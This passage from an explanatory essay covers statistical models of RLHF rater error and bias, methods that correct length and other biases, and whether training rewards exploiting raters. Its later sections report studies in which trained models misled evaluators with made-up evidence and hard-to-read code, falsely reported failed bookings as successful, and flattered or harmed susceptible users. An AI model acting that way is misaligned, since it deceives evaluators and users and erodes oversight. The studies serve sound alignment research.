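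A randomised experiment could test the idea more directly by assigning some raters to a stressful condition and others to a neutral one, then having both groups judge the same pairs. Because both groups would see the same answers, a difference in their choices could not come from the quality of an edit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a comparison of this kind and note that it would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

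### How many labels does an experiment need?

Small biases take large experiments to detect. Suppose that a developer shows raters an original answer beside an edited copy of equal quality. Noisy-rational raters would pick the copy 50% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a true rate of 53%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent labels needed is:

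n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

If raters judge each version against a third answer instead, the developer has to compare two estimated win rates. Detecting a change from 50% to 53% then takes about 4,400 labels for each version.

Labels from one rater are not fully independent, because a rater who favours the edited copy once will tend to do so again. If each rater gives m labels with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number rises by the *design effect*:

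design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 labels per rater and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the experiment needs about twice as many labels. Even a correlation this small means that raters' individual rates of choosing the copy have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The table shows what the same correlation implies for other workloads.

| Labels per rater | Total labels needed | Raters needed |
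|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 260 |
| 50 | 4,300 | 87 |
| 200 | 10,800 | 55 |

The experiment needs at least about 44 raters, no matter how many labels each one provides. With only 12 raters, it could not reliably detect a shift smaller than about 6 points, even with unlimited labels from each.

The real correlation may be higher. In the *JudgmentBench* experiment, the excellent documents' win rate fell by 26.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 41. If the 300 judgments had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide. Since each lawyer made 25 judgments on average, this suggests a correlation of roughly 0.1. That would raise the number of labels needed in the 50-label example from 4,300 to nearly 13,000.

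Raters who share an employer or a set of instructions may also make similar choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose these numbers for illustration and say that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. An experimenter can limit the problem by randomising the versions within each group, so that a shared preference affects both versions equally.

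## What goes wrong when bias is treated as noise?

Detecting a small bias takes thousands of labels, so a developer may prefer to treat every error as random and accept a slightly wrong rater model. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the wrong model distorts the reward. In the running example, A is better than B by 1, but a noisy-rational fit puts B ahead by 0.5.

### Do small errors in the rater model stay small?

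Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They studied demonstrations, not comparisons, and measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. This divergence is zero if the model gives every action the right probability, and it grows as the model's probabilities move away from the real ones.

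Even a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can provably lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of demonstrations and any error above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour the model describes to within that error, but whose true reward is far from the one the model infers. The wider the range of candidate rewards, the larger the mistake can be.

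The proof assumes that the person has a quirk affecting exactly the actions in the data. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a researcher sees them pick 0.99. Using a noisy-rational model, the researcher would infer that they like high numbers. But they might like low numbers and have a strange attraction to numbers extremely close to 0.99. If that range is narrow enough, they pick from it perhaps once in 1,000 tries, so the model describes their behaviour almost correctly even though it gets their preferences completely wrong.

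Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The construction is also hard to reproduce with comparisons, because a rater has only two options and so a quirk can't be confined to a narrow range of them. If a model's divergence from a rater's choices on a pair is 0.001, its predicted win rate is wrong by at most about two percentage points. That error matters only on very easy pairs, where a small change in the win rate implies a large change in the reward, as with lapses.

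Under two assumptions, Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. One is that the reward is identifiable, so that a researcher with the correct model of the person would find a single best-fitting reward. The other is *strong log-concavity*. If a researcher plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. (Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this assumption fails.) Then:

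average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The limit on the squared error grows linearly with the model's divergence, so a researcher has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

The bound gives little protection against a strong bias. In the running example, the noisy-rational model with the correct rewards predicts that A wins 73% of labels, but A wins 38%, which gives a divergence of 0.27. If no two rewards differ by more than 1, c is about 0.20 for the Bradley-Terry model. The bound then allows an error of up to 1.7 in the reward difference, and the actual error is 1.5. Either error is large enough to rank the worse answer first. A developer also can't use the labels to check whether the rater model has improved, because a shared bias explains the labels as well as a different reward does.

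Hong and colleagues tested the theory with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled landings and treated that policy as the true human behaviour. They then built the assumed models by mixing it with a near-optimal player in different proportions. The reward error shrank as the mixture got closer to the human behaviour, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake about the reward.

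This is encouraging, but the researchers had to infer only one number, and every change to the model moved the estimate closer to the true value. Adding a lapse rate to a rater model that leaves out a length bias is not guaranteed to improve the estimates.

### When a biased person reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked whether biases make a person's reward harder to infer even for someone who knows exactly what the biases are. In small artificial tasks, they simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds, at some strength, made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses.

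In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferred speed, so the manoeuvre revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if they strongly wanted to go fast, and merged normally if they cared less. With four possible rewards, the short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about half of the information needed to identify the right one, compared with less than 1% for the far-sighted driver's.

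The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues instead assumed random noise with a β of 10, the inferred rewards could be worse than the initial guess made without using the behaviour. This wrong assumption affected the results far more than which irrationality was present. Part of the harm may have come from the high β, since fitting β recovered much of the loss in one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. Even a rough idea of the bias often helped. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming random noise, as did assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

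The same contrast can arise with comparisons. Suppose a developer thinks A and B are equally likely to be better by 1, and sees ten labels from the length-biased raters, four for A and six for B. If the developer assumes random noise with a β of 1, their confidence in B rises to 88%, which is worse than ignoring the labels. If they know that the raters overrate B by 1.5 because of its length, the same ten labels make them 98% confident in A, because with a bias that large, B would probably have received more than six votes if it were better.

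A choice made with a known bias can even reveal more than an unbiased one. If a rater who never makes random errors picks A over B, a developer learns only that A is better. If the rater also overvalues B by 1.5 because of its length and still picks A, the developer learns that A is better by more than 1.5. Random errors can be informative too. A rater who always picks the better answer reveals only the order, whereas how often a noisy-rational rater picks it also reflects the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove a version of this for a choice between two actions, which has the same form as a comparison.

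Their measurements are harder to apply to comparisons of text. Short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control affect plans that unfold over many steps, and have no obvious counterpart in a choice between two finished texts. Chan and colleagues also simulated all the people, so they knew each bias exactly. Neither their study nor the Lunar Lander test shows how much a preference for long or confident answers would distort a real reward model.

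### Lowering β on suspect labels

Horter and colleagues, who object to a fixed β, keep the noisy-rational formula but give each label its own β. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the recorded choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. Then:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for the larger of the two datasets (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. Because D describes the chosen answer rather than the question, a label should keep nearly its full weight when the question invites a mistake and the rater avoids it.

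Horter and colleagues constructed the labels, rather than collecting them from raters, using two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired a sound answer with one that the bias would produce, then created three labels favoring the biased answer and one favoring the sound answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave the sound answer.

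| Training | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None on these labels | about 41% | 42.4% |
| β fixed at 1 | about 10% | about 2% |
| β set by the AI judge | 49.2% | 67.6% |

The improvement over the original model was statistically significant on CogBias but not on BRU, which has only 21 test questions. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1 on both datasets, and so did random values.

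Suppose 300 labels favour the biased answer and 100 favour the sound one. When the two fitted rewards are equal, each label pushes the reward difference towards the answer it favours, with a strength proportional to β.

| β on biased labels | β on sound labels | Pull towards biased answer | Pull towards sound answer | Answer ahead after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 100 | Biased, by 1.1 |
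| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60 | 20 | Biased, by 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 60 | 90 | Sound, by 0.66 |

Lowering β equally for all labels leaves the biased answer ahead. If nothing else limits the rewards, it also widens the gap, because a smaller β needs a larger reward difference to produce the same 75% win rate. To reverse the order, β on the biased labels has to be less than a third of β on the sound ones. If β is 0.2 for labels classified as biased and 0.9 for those classified as sound, a detector that errs at random would have to classify more than 89% of labels correctly to reverse the order. If all 400 labels favoured the biased answer, no positive β values could put the sound answer first.

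The gain therefore comes from the bias detector, not from β. For the 21 biases in CogBias that the AI judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. In a test on BRU, Horter and colleagues set β by whether the question invited a bias, ignoring which answer the label favoured. Of the trained model's answers, 9.4% were sound, no better than with a fixed β.

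The fixed-β models are a weak comparison because they had no access to the judge. A judge that can identify the biased answer could also choose between the answers, and a developer could train on those choices without the misleading labels. After Horter and colleagues corrected the judge with 20 answered examples for each bias, it gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 82.2% of CogBias validation pairs. Training on the judge's choices would show whether the constructed human labels added anything.

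The method would also be harder to apply to raters' preference for long answers. The Linda question has one right answer, but when raters choose a longer answer, it may actually be better, and an AI judge may favour long answers too. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism, but defend the practice on the ground that psychologists have documented these particular errors for decades.

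### Inferring errors in the labels

Other methods look for wrong labels without naming a bias. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, assume that raters share one collective preference and that each label reports it correctly or incorrectly. If η is the rater's reliability and p is the language model's current probability that the chosen answer is truly better, the probability that the label is correct is:

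w = p × η / [p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)]

Training then gives the label a weight of w and the opposite label a weight of 1 − w. The rater's new η is the average of w over their labels. A wrong click on an easy pair gets a low w and does little harm. Cao and colleagues report that this improved four existing training methods, with win rates up to 7.0% higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers.

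When raters share a bias, the same mechanism can discount the labels that are correct. Suppose that η is 0.9 and the language model has already learned from other pairs that longer answers usually win. Answer A is better than B but shorter, so the model gives it only a 5% chance of being the better one. A label for A then has a w of 0.32, so training treats the label as probably wrong and pushes the model mostly towards B.

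Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each rater's true reliability, but only if the language model's probabilities already match the true collective preference. A model that has absorbed a shared bias doesn't meet that condition. They also say that structured disagreements between raters are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that learns a single preference. Mara, the careful rater who prefers warm answers, lost much of her influence because her disagreements with other raters were mistaken for noise.

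Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model reversed labels as Crowd-BT does, but let the probability of a reversal, ε, vary from pair to pair instead of from rater to rater. Their method, flipping-aware direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a logistic formula to predict ε from features of the pair, such as the average length of the two answers and the size of the gap between them. If ε exceeds one half, training favours the answer that the recorded label marks as worse.

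Xu and colleagues deliberately chose features that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. The formula can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but not that they favour the longer answer. Suppose again that one answer is longer by one unit and the length bias is 1.5. If the shorter answer is better by 1, it would win 73% of labels without the bias but wins only 38% with it, and matching that rate requires an ε of 0.77. If the longer answer is better by 1, the bias raises its share from 73% to 92%, which no ε from 0 to 1 can produce. A length bias makes some better answers win too rarely and others too often, whereas reversing labels can only make the better answer win less often if it would otherwise win most of them.

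The method did very well on errors of the kind it models. When Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in the HH Golden dataset, a small language model trained with flipping-aware DPO predicted 98.8% of the clean test preferences, against 62.0% for the next best method and 58.6% for ordinary DPO. But they chose which labels to reverse with a formula based on the same family of features that the method uses. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, with no added errors, prediction accuracy rose from 68.2% with ordinary DPO to 73.1% with the method, while the quality of the answers hardly changed (win rates of 66.9% and 67.0%).

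### Modelling the bias directly

BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, includes the direction of the bias. The developer names a feature, and training estimates how strongly raters favour it. Suppose the bias is 1.5 towards length and the fitted rewards are still equal. A label favouring the longer answer then has a weight of σ(−1.5), or 0.18, and one favouring the shorter answer has a weight of 0.82. Under ordinary DPO, both weights would be 0.5.

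In the running example, about 62 of the 100 labels favor B and 38 favor A. The B labels have a total pull of about 11 and the A labels about 31, so A moves ahead. BA-DPO thus learns most from the labels that go against the bias, the same labels that Cao and colleagues' method may treat as errors. BA-DPO doesn't need an AI judge to inspect each label, but the developer has to choose the feature and decide how much of the shared preference counts as bias.

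In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, raters tended to favour answers signed with women's names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With BA-DPO, the probability was about 55%. With Group-DRO, a method for handling disagreement between groups of raters, it was 93%, because all the groups shared this bias.

Ferrara and colleagues also used the real comparisons in MultiPref, with length as the specified feature. The table shows results for a small language model. The gap is the trained model's accuracy at predicting new labels on pairs whose lengths differ greatly, minus its accuracy on other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the model has learned the raters' preference for length.

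| Training | Average length in tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 |
| BA-DPO | 335 to 341 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| R-DPO, a length correction | 311 | −0.04 |
| SamPO, a length correction | 421 | 0.09 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 0.12 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, since longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that it overcorrected and made the model favour short answers. They didn't compare BA-DPO with the two label-error methods, so the argument that BA-DPO handles shared bias better rests only on the formulas.

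### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting for length can also shift the problem to another feature. In the MultiPref experiment, R-DPO at its published strength shortened answers to 138 tokens, but the share of answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, rose from 62% under ordinary DPO to 70%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is a general risk. They trained a language model with three billion parameters against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the answers also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused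 the shift.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the change as redirected optimisation. If a reward model rewards both length and confidence, a system that can no longer gain by writing more can still gain by sounding more confident. A simpler explanation may account for part of the change. Qualifications take up words, so a system pushed to be brief may drop them first. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have judged the correction successful.

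Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each unit of length and 0.5 for each unit of confidence. Subtracting the length effect leaves the confidence effect at 0.5 on the same answers, so nothing seems worse. The harm appears only after training, when the system produces answers that are more confident than those in the fixed set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the true reward of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting biases reported enough evidence to make this distinction.

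They recommend testing a correction on the system's output after optimisation, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. The same precaution applies to a bias term in a rater model. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, raters favoured two features of the signatures, one signalling gender and the other race. When the researchers named only one feature, BA-DPO removed only part of the bias towards it and left the other bias in place.

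## Can fitted models show whether influencing raters would pay?

A developer who has corrected the biases they can name still has to ask which of the raters' other errors an AI system could exploit. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) approach this kind of question with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram represents the system's decision, another represents the reward that training maximises, and the rest represent other relevant factors.

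In RLHF, the decision is which response to write. This determines the response's accuracy and length, which both affect the rater's label, and the label determines the reward. The response's position on the screen also affects the label, but the response doesn't affect its position, because the interface assigns it at random.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. Such a chain runs through length but not through screen position.

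In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, a chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. They acknowledge that the diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. A fitted rater model might make that comparison possible, because its coefficients estimate how much each variable affects the label.

Changing what the system is rewarded for can remove a chain. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender system is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. Changing the real user's opinions then doesn't increase its reward, as long as the model predicts what the user would have clicked before any influence. Finishing the reward model before training the system offers similar protection, because new responses can't alter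 old labels. But if earlier responses misled the raters who gave those labels, the reward model will favour whatever misled them.

### Three ways to win a label

Let A be the system's response and B the response it competes with. The rater model with a bias term, and with a β that depends on the comparison, is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(A, B) × [r(A) − r(B)] + b × [x(A) − x(B)])

The system can affect this probability through A's quality r, through the feature x, and through β, because some responses are harder to judge than others. For small changes to A:

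change in log-odds ≈ β × (change in r) + b × (change in x) + [r(A) − r(B)] × (change in β)

The first term is the improvement the developer wants. The second comes from exploiting a bias, and the third from changing how well the rater tells the responses apart.

Suppose A is worse than B by 1, the two are equally long, β is 2, and b is 1.5. The table shows what A gains from each change.

| Change to A | Log-odds | A's share of labels |
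|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12% |
| Better by 0.75 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Longer by 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Harder to judge (β falls to 0.5) | −0.5 | 38% |
| Longer by 1 and harder to judge | 1 | 73% |

Improving the answer, padding it and obscuring it can all raise the win rate by the same amount. Confusing the rater is therefore rewarded, even though the errors it causes are random. From A's 38% win rate, a reward model that assumes a β of 2 everywhere would estimate that A is worse by only 0.25, so obscuring the answer would add as much reward as improving its quality by 0.75 units.

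However, confusing raters can't by itself raise a worse response's win rate above 50%, and it lowers a better response's win rate. A response that is better by 1 unit wins 88% of labels at a β of 2 but only 62% at 0.5. A system that usually has the better answer wins more labels by making that answer easy to check, so obscurity mainly helps on tasks that the system does badly.

The last row combines confusion with a bias, and the worse response wins most of the labels. This assumes the rater still notices length when the content becomes hard to judge. If confusion weakened the reaction to length by the same factor, A would win only 47% of the labels.

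An error classed as noise can therefore still do harm if the system controls its source. The system can't exploit a tired rater's slips if they are equally common whatever it writes, but it can if dense answers cause them.

### Exploitable errors are harder to identify

Developers can most easily measure the errors that a system can't use.

| Source of error | Can the system control it? | Can ordinary comparisons identify it? |
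|---|---|---|
| Preference for one side of the screen | No, if positions are random | Yes |
| Slips at a constant rate | No | Partly, from very easy pairs |
| Differences between raters' length biases | Only if it can tell raters apart | Yes, if enough raters judge the same pairs |
| Length bias that all raters share | Yes | No |
| Difficulty of judging a response | Yes | Only if the developer restricts how β varies |

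This mismatch arises because the interface varies position independently of the response, which lets a developer identify a position effect and also prevents the system from exploiting it. Length, however, is part of the response, so the system can control it, and a length bias that raters share can go undetected in the fitted reward.

Developers can still use the labels to predict what training will favour. If β is 1 and b is 1.5, the system gains from an extra unit of length as long as it lowers quality by less than 1.5 units. A model that counts the bias as part of the reward makes the same prediction. A developer can infer from either model that answers will probably get longer, but not whether longer answers exploit the raters or serve them better.

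### Why old coefficients may fail on new outputs

Even a coefficient from a careful experiment describes only the responses that raters saw. Training pushes the model toward responses that score higher than those, and the fitted relationship may not hold for them.

Suppose that length differences in the data never exceeded one unit, and b is 1.5. The fitted model then predicts that a response four units longer than an equally good competitor will win 99.8% of labels. But if raters notice only which response is longer, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done, it will win 82%. The share could be even lower if very long answers annoy them. In these cases the fitted model overestimates how much the system could gain.

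A fitted model can also miss a rater weakness entirely. If none of the existing responses contains an invented statistic, the labels contain no evidence of how raters react to one, and the model has no coefficient for it. Training might still reinforce invented statistics if raters approve of them.

A coefficient's meaning can change even if its value doesn't. Suppose that 80% of responses with a statistic are correct, compared with 50% of those without. Raters who can't check the facts will pick correct answers more often if they favour responses with statistics. If training then adds a statistic to every response without making any more accurate, raters may react to statistics exactly as before, but doing so no longer helps them find correct answers.

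Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, shows whether raters still choose what the reward model predicts, but not whether the raters' choices are correct. Testing that requires questions with known answers and judgements from before and after training.

### Raters' errors before and after training

Wen and colleagues collected such judgements for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could write and run their own tests.

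The researchers trained the question-answering model against two rewards, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that came from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows, in percentages, how people judged the outputs before and after training.

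| Task and reward | Error rate, before | Error rate, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Less effort doesn't explain the extra errors, since the students spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds against 540). Random noise doesn't easily explain the 58.5% either, because about half of the answers to the questions were correct, so evaluators who guessed would have been wrong about half the time.

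Wen and colleagues found signs of both unwanted ways of getting a better label. The trained question-answering model produced more convincing made-up evidence for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer small named functions. Evaluators then relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

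Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for this training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the passages severely. According to a check with GPT-4o, the remaining text was too short to settle 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passages. In the diagram, the cuts nearly removed the chain that runs through correctness, which left a persuasive argument as the main way to earn reward.

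Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and a newer language model, and gave both models the full passages. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, correctness stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain all of the original result.

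They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They suspect that a limit on output length encouraged dense programs. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic setup.

People did make the errors in the table, so the study is still good evidence that AI outputs can mislead evaluators who are trying to be accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF tends to produce such outputs.

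### Targeting susceptible users

A chatbot's own users give it more information than paid raters do, because they tell it about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

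The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour in some way. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans, report failed bookings as successful and agree with extreme opinions. They then made only some users in the emotional-support conversations susceptible, meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Each conversation began with background information about the user. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with almost everyone else.

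An average bias coefficient would not show this danger. Suppose 98% of users prefer an honest answer to a flattering one, with log-odds of 1, and the other 2% prefer the flattering one, with log-odds of 3.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Share of comparisons won against the other kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Always flattering | 28% |
| Always honest | 71.7% |
| Flattering only with the 2% | 73.5% |

Fitting a model with one coefficient for all users would correctly show that flattery loses points on average. But a system that can recognise the exceptions gains nearly two points by flattering only those users. To predict this gain, the developer would need to estimate how biases differ between users and know what the system can infer about each one.

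Williams and colleagues point out that targeting is harder with paid annotators, because the system usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can then gain only from weaknesses that are common or strong enough that exploiting them helps on average. The exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about who they are.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Safety examples barely helped in the emotional-support conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

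Like Wen and colleagues' experiment, this one measured influence on labels, but none of its labels came from real people. It shows that a model can learn to find a small susceptible group through training, but it doesn't show how large that group is among actual users. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence about paid annotators but accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

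### Changing what the rater wants

So far the rewards r have stayed fixed, but a system could also win labels by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each person has a changeable *cognitive state*, made up of preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgements. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

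By their definition, a system influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect.

In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this, so the first exposure has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. If training adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, influencing him increases the total reward once the system plans at least three steps ahead.

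Training only on immediate results doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people. For example, clickbait can be the best choice for a system that considers only one step, because the system ignores the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues also liken standard RLHF to an objective that judges everything by the person's final state, since raters evaluate a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Under that objective, influencing a rater can be rewarded even in a single step.

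A rater model with fixed rewards can't represent a change in raters' preferences. If raters come to value a confident style more over several months, the fit will average their old and new preferences. A developer could look for the change by having raters judge the same pairs again at intervals. Comparing people who use the system with a randomly chosen group who don't would match Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence.

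Finding influence wouldn't show that it was harmful. A tutor also changes what students think is a good answer, and Carroll and colleagues note that the mathematics of Bob's case could equally describe a welcome change. They compare eight objectives for a system that can alter preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to no action, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. Their argument is theoretical and uses constructed examples, so it provides no estimate of how much real systems change raters' preferences.

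### Do persuasion experiments apply to labels?

Persuasion experiments provide estimates, but of a different quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

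AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage over the debaters to the amount of information it delivers. When they restricted an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of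 only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

If raters behave the same way, a system could win labels by making more claims, and it would lose few labels for false ones because raters would have low sensitivity to errors. But these experiments measured beliefs and donations, not labels on AI outputs. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that training on human feedback would teach it to do so. Participants were also giving their own opinions, whereas a rater has to judge someone else's answer and may have instructions and time to check it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI changed voting preferences, purchases and willingness to sign petitions, but these are also beliefs or actions rather than labels.

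Researchers could measure influence on labels directly by randomly assigning raters to read a persuasive or a neutral explanation before they judge a pair with a known answer, then comparing the two groups' error rates.

The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who returned five to ten months later. Fading gives little protection against a system that influences raters to get better labels, because raters usually judge a response straight after reading it, when its effect is likely to be strongest. Fading matters more for the lasting changes in preference that Carroll and colleagues describe.
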